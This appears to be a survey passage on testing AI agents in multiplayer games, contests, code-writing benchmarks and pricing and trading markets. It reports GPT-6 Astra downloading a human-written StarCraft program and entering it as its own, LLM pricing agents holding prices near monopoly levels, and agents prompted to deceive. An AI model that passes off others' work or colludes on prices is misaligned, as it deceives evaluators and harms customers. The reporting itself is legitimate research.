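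Everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium, and each player then averages a third of a point. Suppose Ann always plays heads and Bob always plays tails, while Carl keeps tossing his coin. Carl matches one of them every time, so the other wins. Ann and Bob average half a point each and Carl gets nothing. No other strategy would help him, because heads gives the point to Bob and tails gives it to Ann.

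This is an equilibrium too, since Ann or Bob would average only a sixth of a point by switching. Carl's coin toss is therefore part of one equilibrium where he gets a third of a point and another where he gets zero. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that, in general, a game with more than two players has no single value. Exploitability is a shortfall from that value, so it has no clear meaning in these games.

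It isn't obvious what an agent should aim for instead. Brown and Sandholm (2019) aimed to beat top professionals at six-player poker. Their agent, Pluribus, did so with a strategy that never adapted to its opponents, so methods developed for two players can still work in some larger games. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) proposes an equal share of the winnings as the goal, but no strategy can guarantee even that in Odd One Out.

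### Alliances and talk

Ann and Bob have in effect formed an alliance, which can be hard to do. Hughes and colleagues had two simple learning programs play Odd One Out against a third player that never changed its choice. A learner could win the point only by not matching the third player while the other learner matched it. Both learners therefore drifted towards never matching, and the third player won every point. The learners could have averaged half a point each by taking turns to match. In a sample of 1,000 random three-player games, 54% contained a dilemma of this kind, in which two players would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

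Players who can talk can try to arrange an alliance explicitly. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-player conquest game in which players make private deals that nobody enforces. When the researchers barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Prompting it to deceive others when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. Lying may work less well in business, where a victim can remember it the next time. The strongest of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6% of its games, close to the 41.5% won by the 40 students and faculty members who played from the same starting positions.

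### The MindGames contest

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a contest in 2025 to test how well agents model beliefs, detect deception and coordinate. Teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds. *MINDGAMES* describes the rules, including what happens when an agent makes an invalid move.

| Game | Players | What they do | After an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
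| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide 20 units among three fields in each round; whoever wins more fields wins the round | Two in a row lose the game |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Chat, then cooperate or defect with each opponent separately, for five rounds | The software plays "cooperate" instead |
| Codenames | Two pairs | One partner gives a one-word clue, and the other guesses which words on the board belong to the pair | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
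| Secret Mafia | 6 | Two secret mafia members remove players at night; by day everyone talks and votes someone out | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the software corrects some other errors |

Adding a third player to the prisoner's dilemma can turn a winning strategy into a losing one. Suppose each pair of players gets the usual payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator), and the highest total wins. An agent that always defects beats a single tit-for-tat opponent 9 to 4 over five rounds. Against two such opponents, it scores 10 in the first round but only 2 in each of the other four, for a total of 18. The opponents keep cooperating with each other, so each scores 3 in the first round and 4 in each later one, and beats the defector with a total of 19.

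This may explain why a small agent from the team RLGaming won only 1.9% of its 257 games of the prisoner's dilemma. The team reports that its trained agents tended towards always defecting. RLGaming also entered GPT-5 in another division, with a prompt to cooperate early to build trust and then defect. Two versions of that entry won 69% and 86% of their games, though against different opponents.

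In the contest's first stage, from July to October 2025, teams could enter agents on an open ladder, watch them play and submit improved versions. The organizers kept some weak agents online so that opponents were always available, which let entrants raise their ratings by beating these agents repeatedly. For the second stage, in October and November, the organizers froze the entries and reset the ratings. Each agent had to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia or 30 of each of the other three games. One division admitted only open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the other admitted any model. The ratings came from TrueSkill, a system that handles games with more than two players and tracks how uncertain each rating is.

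### What the winning agents did

The team In2AI came first in both divisions of the track that combined Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames. It used the same model in both, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that it had trained by reinforcement learning, and finished ahead of entries based on GPT-5.

One difficulty in such training is deciding which moves deserve credit. A good Codenames clue has no visible result if the partner's reply is unreadable, so In2AI left such steps out of the training. It kept invalid moves and penalized them. It also trained against other models instead of copies of its own model, beginning with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which it prompted to be aggressive, cooperative or unpredictable. Later opponents included GPT-5, which some of its main rivals used, so In2AI's win is weaker evidence of how it would do against unfamiliar opponents.

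The team STARS came second among the small models without any training. Its agent wrote and ran code to work out legal moves and check them.

Adding memory to an agent sometimes made it worse. In RLGaming's own tests on Secret Mafia, an 8-billion-parameter model with a carefully written prompt won 25% of its games. When it was also given notes on what players had said and what roles they might have, it won 16.7%. After training on more than 10,000 examples from a stronger model, the version with notes won 45%. A second team, Tungsten, also found that memory hurt a model that had not been trained to use it.

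Revac_8, the top Secret Mafia agent in the open division, used no training. It analysed the game in a private step and wrote its public statement in a separate one, which made it less likely to reveal its role by accident. It also recorded who had accused, defended or voted against whom, and picked a tone for each statement, such as aggressive or sceptical.

### Wins from other agents' errors

The organizers then checked whether the rankings measured skill. In the second stage, at least one agent made an error in 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games, 38.6% of Codenames games and 50.3% of Secret Mafia games. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation, so an agent that often failed to write a valid move would have appeared cooperative. The logs include the original text, so a researcher could count these cases.

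RLGaming's small agent ranked first in its division at Secret Mafia and won 73% of its 130 games. Other players made errors in 129 of them, and 61 ended when another player forfeited. Four more ended because of the agent's own errors. Depending on who won the forfeited games, the agent won anywhere from about half to all of the remaining 65. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, which left little time for deception or detective work.

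In Codenames, an agent can lose because its partner gives an illegal clue. In2AI's small agent made an error in 4 of its 69 games, while other players made errors in 34. The published figures seem to count partners and opponents together, so they don't show how often these errors helped In2AI.

The organizers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects surviving other agents' errors, and that the Codenames ranking reflects both skill and the ability to follow the rules. They consider the other two games easier to interpret. Their rough warning sign is a game where more than 30% of matches contain errors and the typical failure comes less than halfway through the match.

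Even in Colonel Blotto, comparing win rates with error counts reveals a misleading result. Team Corleone's agent won 73 of its 183 games (40%), but 71 of those wins were forfeits by opponents who made invalid moves. It won only 2 of the 112 games that both sides completed. Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, and the five agents' records add up only if 71 of those forfeits went to Corleone. Corleone's win rate therefore mostly reflected how often the scheduler paired it with a broken agent.

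### Saved opponents for later agents

Ratings on a live ladder depend on who else is playing, so the organizers saved some of the best small agents as a fixed set of opponents called MG-Ref. They chose agents that had high ratings and caused relatively few errors. The set contains three agents for Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia.

A new agent plays 198 games against this set of saved agents: 30 of Blotto, 36 each of the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and 96 of Secret Mafia. It rotates through the seats and opponents, and through the team roles in Codenames. Only the new agent's rating changes. Two teams can therefore test their agents months apart under the same conditions. Each agent's report lists its rating, its win rate, its errors and the other players' errors.

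The numbers of games are small. With 30 games of Blotto, the 95% interval for a win rate extends about 18 percentage points either way, so the win rates of two new agents would have to differ by roughly 25 points to show a reliable difference. The organizers also warn that the Secret Mafia set has too few different players to reproduce the contest's ranking.

A fixed set can become outdated as well. All the saved agents use small models from 2025 or earlier, and two of the three prisoner's dilemma opponents won fewer than one game in five in the contest. Strong newcomers might all beat the saved agents almost every time. Anyone can also download the set and train against it, so a high score may come from learning the habits of these few opponents.

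### Cattle Trade

Müller and Müller's *Cattle Trade*, published in May 2026, has no chat but combines auctions, bluffing and bargaining in one game of 50 to 60 turns. Müller and Müller adapted it from a German card game. Four players collect sets of four matching animals, which are worth from 10 points for chickens to 1,000 for horses. The final score is the total value of a player's complete sets multiplied by the number of sets:

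$$\text{score} = n \times (v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n)$$

A set of horses alone scores 1,000, but horses and donkeys (500) together score 2 × 1,500 = 3,000.

On each turn, a player can auction the next card. The others bid, and the auctioneer either sells to the highest bidder or pays that bidder the same amount and keeps the card. A player who bids too much strengthens the auctioneer, which can hurt the other two players.

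The player can instead challenge an opponent for an animal they both own by placing money cards face down. Some money cards are worth nothing, so a thick pile may be a bluff. The opponent can take the pile unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the two players swap piles, and whoever offered more wins the contested animal cards.

Seven low-cost models and three simple programs played in the 242 games. TrackerAgent records every public event, estimates how much money each opponent has left, and bids just above that. SetRaceAgent pursues the sets it is closest to completing. EconomyAgent limits its spending and tries not to enrich wealthy opponents. The table covers the 98 games that Müller and Müller used for their main ranking.

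| Agent | Rating | Points per coin spent | Bids that raised its own leading bid | Auctions in which it bid more than it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 22% | 0% |
| *TrackerAgent* | 28.7 | 1.55 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 7% | 0.35% |
| *SetRaceAgent* | 27.3 | 1.46 | 67% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 5% | 0.43% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 75% | 0.49% |
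| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 75% | 0.47% |
| *EconomyAgent* | 22.1 | 0.78 | 60% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 9% | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 79% | 1.20% |

TrackerAgent ranked above six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent above five. The ratings of neighbouring agents overlap, but the difference between the top and bottom is clear. Six of the models also played 28 games each against three programs at a time, a few of which also count towards the main ranking. An average player would win 7 of the 28. Gemini 3 Flash won 19 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 14, while the other four models each won at most 4.

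### What the action log adds

The software records every bid, offer and counteroffer, so researchers can compare how agents play as well as how often they win. In the 28 games against programs, Claude Haiku 4.5 won twice and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite never won. Their win rates look similar, but they played very differently. Haiku's average bid was 31% of the value of the set the card belonged to, while Flash Lite's was 252%. Flash Lite also bid as aggressively early in the game as late, whereas Gemini 3 Flash started at 26% and rose to 249% as sets neared completion. Flash Lite spent about 1,190 coins for every set it completed, compared with 600 to 750 for the top agents.

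Judging by the log, Gemini should probably spend less, but Haiku's problem is harder to identify, a difference that a developer who saw only the win rates might miss and so give both models the same advice. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite bid almost as low as Haiku, at 36%, and came third. It used its right to keep an auctioned card more often, in 31% of its decisions against Haiku's 20%, which may partly explain the difference in their results. To find out, a tester would have to change only that habit and replay the games.

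Bidding more than one has is a clear mistake. The player must reveal its money, and the auction starts again. None of the programs did this, and even the worst model did it in only 1.2% of auctions, so overbidding alone can't explain much of the difference in results. Points per coin follows the ranking more closely, but partly because it is calculated from the final score.

Müller and Müller also found models making worthless offers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly started challenges after running out of money. In one game it challenged an opponent for a goose with nothing to offer, and a counteroffer of 10 coins was enough to beat it. Gemini 3 Flash made worthless offers too, but to opponents who had no money to counter with. Counting zero-value offers would classify both models' offers as bluffs, so an evaluator needs the surrounding record to tell which ones made sense.

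Self-bidding, or raising one's own leading bid, is harder to judge. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while everyone else passed. It may have mistaken its own bid for a rival's. But the auctioneer can keep a card by matching the highest bid, so a leading bidder may have a reason to raise the price beyond what the auctioneer will pay. The programs, including the two that did well, raised their own bids in 59% to 67% of cases. Müller and Müller therefore don't treat self-bidding as a fault in itself.

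The comparison also favours the programs because TrackerAgent stores every public event exactly, while the models received about ten recent events and their own notes of up to roughly 300 tokens. Some of the models' errors may be failures of memory or arithmetic instead of strategy. The models also ran at low reasoning effort and were not the strongest available, even in May 2026. The results are good evidence that cheap models at low reasoning effort can lose to simple rules, but weak evidence about the best models.

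## Tests in which the agent writes the player

In Cattle Trade, two simple programs written by people ranked above most of the language models. A language model can write such a program too. It then has to decide in advance what to do in every situation, instead of picking each move when its turn comes, so its program is a strategy in the full sense of game theory. Much practical competition works this way. Trading firms and advertisers let programs place their orders and bids because the decisions come too fast for a person to consider each one.

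Having the agent write a program that plays for it removes some of the weaknesses that other tests exposed. A program can keep an exact record of past moves, do arithmetic accurately and use a random number generator to mix its actions. But it can't revise its strategy when an opponent does something its author didn't foresee, and a rival can easily practise against a copy of it thousands of times.

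In *StarCraft: Brood War*, a war game, players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns, so speed matters a great deal. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had agents play the game directly in 171 matches, and none got beyond beginner level. Older models in particular treated it as a turn-based game and lost their bases while they were thinking. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands and never built a combat unit. But thinking longer didn't always hurt. OpenAI's Astra won all 18 of its games at the highest of three effort settings and 14 at the lowest. An agent that writes a program to play for it avoids the problem of delay because it does its thinking before the game starts.

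### One hour to write a StarCraft program

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a C++ program that plays StarCraft. Each model started with a skeleton program that only mines, the source code of three demonstration programs, and two standard libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps. It could compile its code, play practice games, and read a summary and transcript of each game. When the hour ended, the software collected whatever was in the folder, so a model whose code was broken at that point had no program to enter.

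Each model did this five times. Every finished program then played 13 fixed opponents (the three demonstration programs and ten competitive human-written ones) 18 times each on three maps. The score is the percentage of games won, averaged over the five programs.

GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, scoring 37 to 39. Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs (Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain), and no other model did better.

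People have had much longer than an hour to write such programs. The competitions began in 2010, according to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*. McPheeters accepts that the time limit is a factor but points out that the test is also easier than a real tournament because it uses only three maps, all for two players.

The overall score is a weak measure of play against the best programs. Every opponent counts equally, and the top three contribute less than 2 points to Astra's score. A program that always beat the five weakest opponents and always lost to the other eight would score 38, about the same as the models in third to fifth place.

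### Practice and the final opponents

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest programs. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own programs were still losing. The lowest-scoring models rarely or never played them. The early start is evidence against the explanation that strong programmers played these opponents more only because they finished with the weak ones sooner. The link is still only a correlation, since the test covered nine models and did not control how they practised.

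Claude Fable 5.1 is the exception, scoring 37 points despite practising almost entirely against weaker programs. This is less surprising given that the six weaker programs alone are worth up to 46 points.

The practice opponents are also the final opponents, so a high score may partly come from learning their habits, as with the saved MindGames agents. In the first version of the test, described in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), the models' programs also played one another, so each met opponents it had never practised against. The second version dropped those games, which makes scores easier to compare over time but means the programs are no longer tested against unfamiliar opponents.

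The top of the table also changed between the two versions. Claude Opus 5.5 was level with GPT-6 Astra in September but well behind it in October. In between, McPheeters changed the scoring, added an opponent, raised the reasoning effort from "high" to the maximum, and ran each model in its own company's coding tool instead of a neutral program. Any of these changes could have moved Opus down.

Scores also vary by chance between runs of the same model. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst programs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus. If scores are normally distributed, a range of 18 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 8 points and a standard error of 3 to 4 points for the average. The results therefore don't establish an order among the three models that scored between 37 and 39.

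### Rewriting the program between rounds

StarSkirmish scores only the final program. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) lets two models revise their programs over 15 rounds. In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its code, the programs compete, and both models receive the match records. The only other information carried over from earlier rounds is what the models wrote in their own files. LLM Skirmish (2026) has a similar design, with five rounds of a strategy game.

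CodeClash ran 1,680 tournaments with eight models in six games, including poker, tank combat and Core War, in which two programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, followed by GPT-5 and o3. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The main finding is that models often made edits that neither the match records nor their own tests supported. All but the two Claude Sonnet models did so in more than 65% of rounds. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the edits, and its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators in 88% to 94% of a sample. Models often read the first lines of one file and then stated why they had lost, although the deciding moment came later. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about one in five.

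Yang and colleagues also conclude that models adapt poorly after a defeat. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that came right after a loss. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a loss is a sign of a strong opponent. Suppose a model never adapts and wins 95% of rounds against two thirds of its opponents and 20% against the rest. It wins 70% of rounds overall. But 89% of its losses are to the strong opponents, so it wins only 28% of rounds that follow a loss. A fair test would compare rounds against the same opponent.

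In the more informative open-code experiment, Yang and colleagues gave three models their opponent's Core War program from the previous round. Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell from 55% to 53%. GPT-5 looked in 13% of rounds, and its win rate rose from 67% to 75%. Reading an opponent's complete strategy didn't reliably help these models, but it did help newer ones in GENSTRAT's much smaller games.

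In another test, models tried to climb a ladder of human-written programs, ordered from weakest to strongest. The table shows the highest rung each model reached in five attempts and its rating against other models in the same game.

| Model | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble rung, of 58 | Core War rating | Core War rung, of 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,423 | 43 | 1,641 | 205 |
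| GPT-5 | 1,293 | 51 | 1,199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,044 | 54 | 1,043 | 233 |

For these four models, the two rankings are closer to opposite than consistent, although Yang and colleagues call them broadly consistent. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models but climbed the highest of these four. Yang and colleagues also describe the gap to human experts as substantial, which fits Sonnet 4.5's failure to win a single round against one expert's program. But GPT-5 mini got past all but one of the RobotRumble programs and all but four of the Core War programs.

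The ladder is a lenient test, however. A model starts with a working human program instead of a blank file, and it has seven rounds to find a way to beat each opponent. According to the main text, it must win most of those rounds, but under the formula in the appendix it needs to win only three, including the last.

### Poker programs

Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues used the same idea for poker in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*. Each model wrote a program and refined it in five stages, and the programs then played at tables of six. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The top models' programs generally played a balanced or aggressive style, while the lower-ranked ones were more defensive.

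Aggression may have worked because the weaker programs folded too often. If so, it would lose money against opponents who call. In CodeClash's two-player poker, the same Claude model came fifth of eight, while GPT-5 won easily. The two tests had different formats and opponents, so the results don't conflict, but neither shows which model writes the best poker program in general.

### Discovering general methods of play

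All these programs play one game. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a model to write search methods that would work in any game. Their system keeps a store of programs, picks a promising one, has Gemini 3.5 Flash propose changes to the C++ code, and compiles and scores the result. The system does all the testing, so the model can't skip it the way models in CodeClash often did.

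A tree-search player has two parts. The search method decides which continuations to simulate and how to combine their results. The game knowledge estimates which moves look promising, who is ahead and, in card games, what the opponent may hold. A mediocre search can look good when it has excellent knowledge to work with. Li and colleagues therefore compared each new search method *m* with a standard one, *m*<sub>ref</sub>, while giving both the same knowledge κ:

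$$\text{amplification} = \frac{F(m, \kappa) - F(m_{\text{ref}}, \kappa)}{U_{\max} - F(m_{\text{ref}}, \kappa)}$$

*F* is the average result and *U*<sub>max</sub> is the best possible one. For example, if a win is worth 1 and the average rises from 0.2 with the standard method to 0.6 with the new one, the new method has achieved half of the possible improvement. To score new knowledge, the researchers instead kept the search method fixed.

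They ran the whole process five times and compared the resulting methods with 15 established ones, allowing 50 milliseconds per decision. The table shows how often the new methods ranked above PUCT, the standard method, which AlphaZero uses for search.

| Games | Number | Share in which the new methods ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Used during the search for methods | 50 | 65% |
| Existing games held back for testing | 19 | 62% |
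| New games generated from written rules | 360 | 70% |
| Games with neural networks supplying the knowledge | 17 | 53% |

The result for the generated games is the most impressive, because neither the model nor the selection process could have fitted a method to them. With neural networks, the advantage is within the margin of error.

Li and colleagues also measured exploitability, which the system did not optimise, in three small games. In Leduc poker, the new search method with 100 simulations per move was less exploitable than PUCT with 1,000. Adding the new estimates of moves and positions lowered exploitability to 0.91, compared with 2.37 for random play. But it rose to 1.21 when the researchers also added the new method of guessing the opponent's cards from its actions. A worst-case opponent can bet in ways that make such guesses wrong, the usual risk of opponent modelling.

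General search did not make up for the new players' weaker knowledge of each game. Dedicated programs at medium or full strength won nearly every match against them. Even at their easiest settings, the dedicated programs lost more than a tenth of their matches in only one game, Othello.

### What the scores measure

A StarSkirmish or CodeClash score depends on at least three abilities: finding a good strategy, turning it into working code, and using practice to improve it. A model with a good plan but a bug in its scouting code can score as low as one with a poor plan and working code.

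There is some evidence that programming skill matters a lot. StarSkirmish scores rise and fall with scores on olympiad programming problems in C++, which involve no opponent, but only weakly with a broad index of model ability (a rank correlation of 0.26). With only nine models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

A score can reflect someone else's work. In a live StarSkirmish event in October 2026, separate from the scored benchmark, GPT-6 Astra was losing to human-written programs when it downloaded Stardust and entered it as its own. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reports that McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. The October benchmark gives the models no internet access, so they cannot download another program this way.

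To separate strategy from programming, a tester could have each model write its plan in words, covering the opening, when to attack and how to respond to what the opponent builds. Every model would then code every plan. Suppose model A's plan scores 45 when A codes it and 30 when B does, while B's plan scores 44 when A codes it and 31 when B does. The plans are about equally good, and A is the better programmer. If B's plan instead scored much lower than A's whichever model coded it, B's main weakness would be strategy. Some plans will suit their own author's coding habits, so the two abilities won't separate perfectly. Li and colleagues made a simpler comparison of this kind with PokerSkill, supplying expert strategy to several models and measuring how much they still lost.

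Testing how well a model uses its practice time needs a separate comparison. The tester would set the practice schedule in a random half of the runs, with a fixed number of games against each opponent, and let the model choose in the rest. If a model did much better with the fixed schedule, it chose its practice games badly. Final matches against programs that no model had practised against would show whether a model had learned to play StarCraft or only to beat those 13 opponents.

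Five runs per condition would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points between two conditions if a model's scores vary from run to run as much as Astra's. For Gemini 4 Argon, the difference would have to be about 10 points.

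## Pricing, trade and crisis games where winning is the wrong measure

In poker or StarCraft, a tester can score agents by who wins. When two agents set competing prices or haggle over a bicycle, both can gain or both can lose, so the tester first has to decide what a good result is. The standard could be the agent's own profit, the total gain of everyone affected, how evenly they share it, or whether the agent kept to the law. The same agents can rank differently under each standard. For example, in the coin-sharing game where a small model learned to exploit a larger one, a lie that earned the liar 10 extra points left its partner 100 points worse off.

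### A market with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for two competing firms. They used a simulated market that is standard in research on pricing software. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm *i* sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2 - p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2 - p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2 - p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

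We can read *q*ᵢ as the number of customers, out of 100, who buy from firm *i*. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how loyal customers are, and with a smaller number, they would switch more readily to the cheaper firm. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so firm *i*'s profit is (*p*ᵢ − 1)*q*ᵢ.

The table applies the formula to two reference prices. The first, 1.47, is what both firms charge at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and economists treat it as the competitive price. The second, 1.92, is what a monopolist that owned both firms would charge. The customers' gain is how much better off, in money, the 100 customers are than if neither product existed.

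| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | Both firms | Customers' gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| A charges 1.47, B charges 1.92 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 107.6 |

Of these three outcomes, firm A earns the most by undercutting B. The two firms together earn the most when both charge 1.92, and customers do best when both charge 1.47. Customers lose more from the high price than the firms gain, so the combined total for firms and customers is also highest at the low price. A tester who recorded only which firm earned more would score the first two rows as draws and miss these differences.

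### What the models charged

For their main experiment, Fish and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for the next round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit, but they did not provide the demand formula or suggest cooperating. The two agents could communicate only through their prices.

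The researchers first checked that a model could price sensibly without a competitor. GPT-4 found the best price for a lone seller in all three trials, and the other four models never did. Without this check, a high price in the two-firm market might have meant only that the agent was bad at pricing.

They then compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. The first reminded the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. The second mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The extra information in the second prompt can't explain the difference, because agents with the first prompt already knew it. They said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price than the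 competitor's typically sells more.

Researchers often summarize such results with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit when both charge the competitive price (22.29 in this market), and πᴹ is the profit when both charge the monopoly price (33.75). GPT-4 agents with the second prompt earned 28.62 on average, so their index was (28.62 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or 0.55. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the first prompt. Those agents earned 27.19, which gives an index of 0.43.

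GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 did with the second prompt, even though its average price was higher (1.79 against 1.69). If both firms had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned about 32.5, an index of 0.89. Prices must therefore have differed a lot between firms, rounds or runs, which the average doesn't show.

An instruction can also fail to have its expected effect. In theory, firms that care less about the future find it harder to keep prices high, because they have less to fear from a price war. A third prompt told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often than with the second prompt.

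### How prices stay high

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. To test whether this expectation influenced the GPT-4 agents, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The researchers deleted the agent's other notes in both cases, so the deletion can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions. What the agents wrote about price wars affected their prices, though the effect was small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92.

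The other half of the theory is that agents punish price cuts. With the first prompt, an agent's price fell by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its competitor had cut in the previous round. Prices also adjusted gradually, so a lasting cut by the competitor would eventually lower the agent's price by about a fifth of that cut. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme.

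The estimated reaction looks too mild to deter price cuts. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, the most profitable price against a competitor at 1.92. Its profit rises from 33.7 to about 41, and would still be about 39 after the other firm fully reacted. The agents might have reacted more strongly to a large, sudden cut than the estimate suggests. But if the estimate is roughly right, undercutting would have been more profitable, and prices stayed high mainly because the agents held back from it.

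Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, also found that agents seldom retaliated in a four-firm version of this market. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four AI companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. The firms in a market ran either one model, two models with two firms each, or all four models. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. After the first 30 rounds, the Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five.

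### Low profits without competition

The next table shows Lee's results for markets where all four firms used the same model. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The customers' index is 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the monopoly price, so a negative figure means customers did worse than under a monopoly.

| Model | Profit index | Average price | Customers' index |
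|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |

GPT-5 nano's prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, and the firms earned less than they would have under competition. Judged by the profit index alone, its market would look the most competitive. Four of the 20 Gemini runs also got stuck at too high a price, 3.00, which is where every Gemini agent happened to open. Each firm in those runs earned less than half of the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Prices this high are bad for both customers and the firms' owners.

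When different models shared a market, the ranking by each model's own profit changed again. In markets with two firms per model, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 nano. Gemini opened at the highest price and tended to keep prices up across the market, while its competitors charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Lee reports the same ranking for markets with one firm per model, but Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the averages given for those markets. The ranking will soon be out of date because it comes from small models tested with a single prompt.

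The same reversal occurred between the two GPT-4 prompts. When both agents in a market used the first prompt, they earned more than when both used the second. But when Fish and colleagues gave each agent a different prompt, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Which prompt is more profitable therefore depends on the competitor's prompt.

### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person's answers and a $100 budget went into their agent's prompt. The agents posted offers and haggled in ordinary language on the company's chat system, and nobody approved the deals before they were final.

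Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

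Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it received $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each in the mixed runs. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike from Opus and $38 from Haiku. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so part of the advantage may come from Opus finding better opportunities. Asking an agent to negotiate aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales.

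A better agent gets its user a better price entirely at the other side's expense. By these estimates, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a deal would change the price by only $0.23, so if everyone upgrades, nobody gets noticeably better prices. People might still gain if stronger agents found more worthwhile trades, but prices don't measure that. Even in the real run, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

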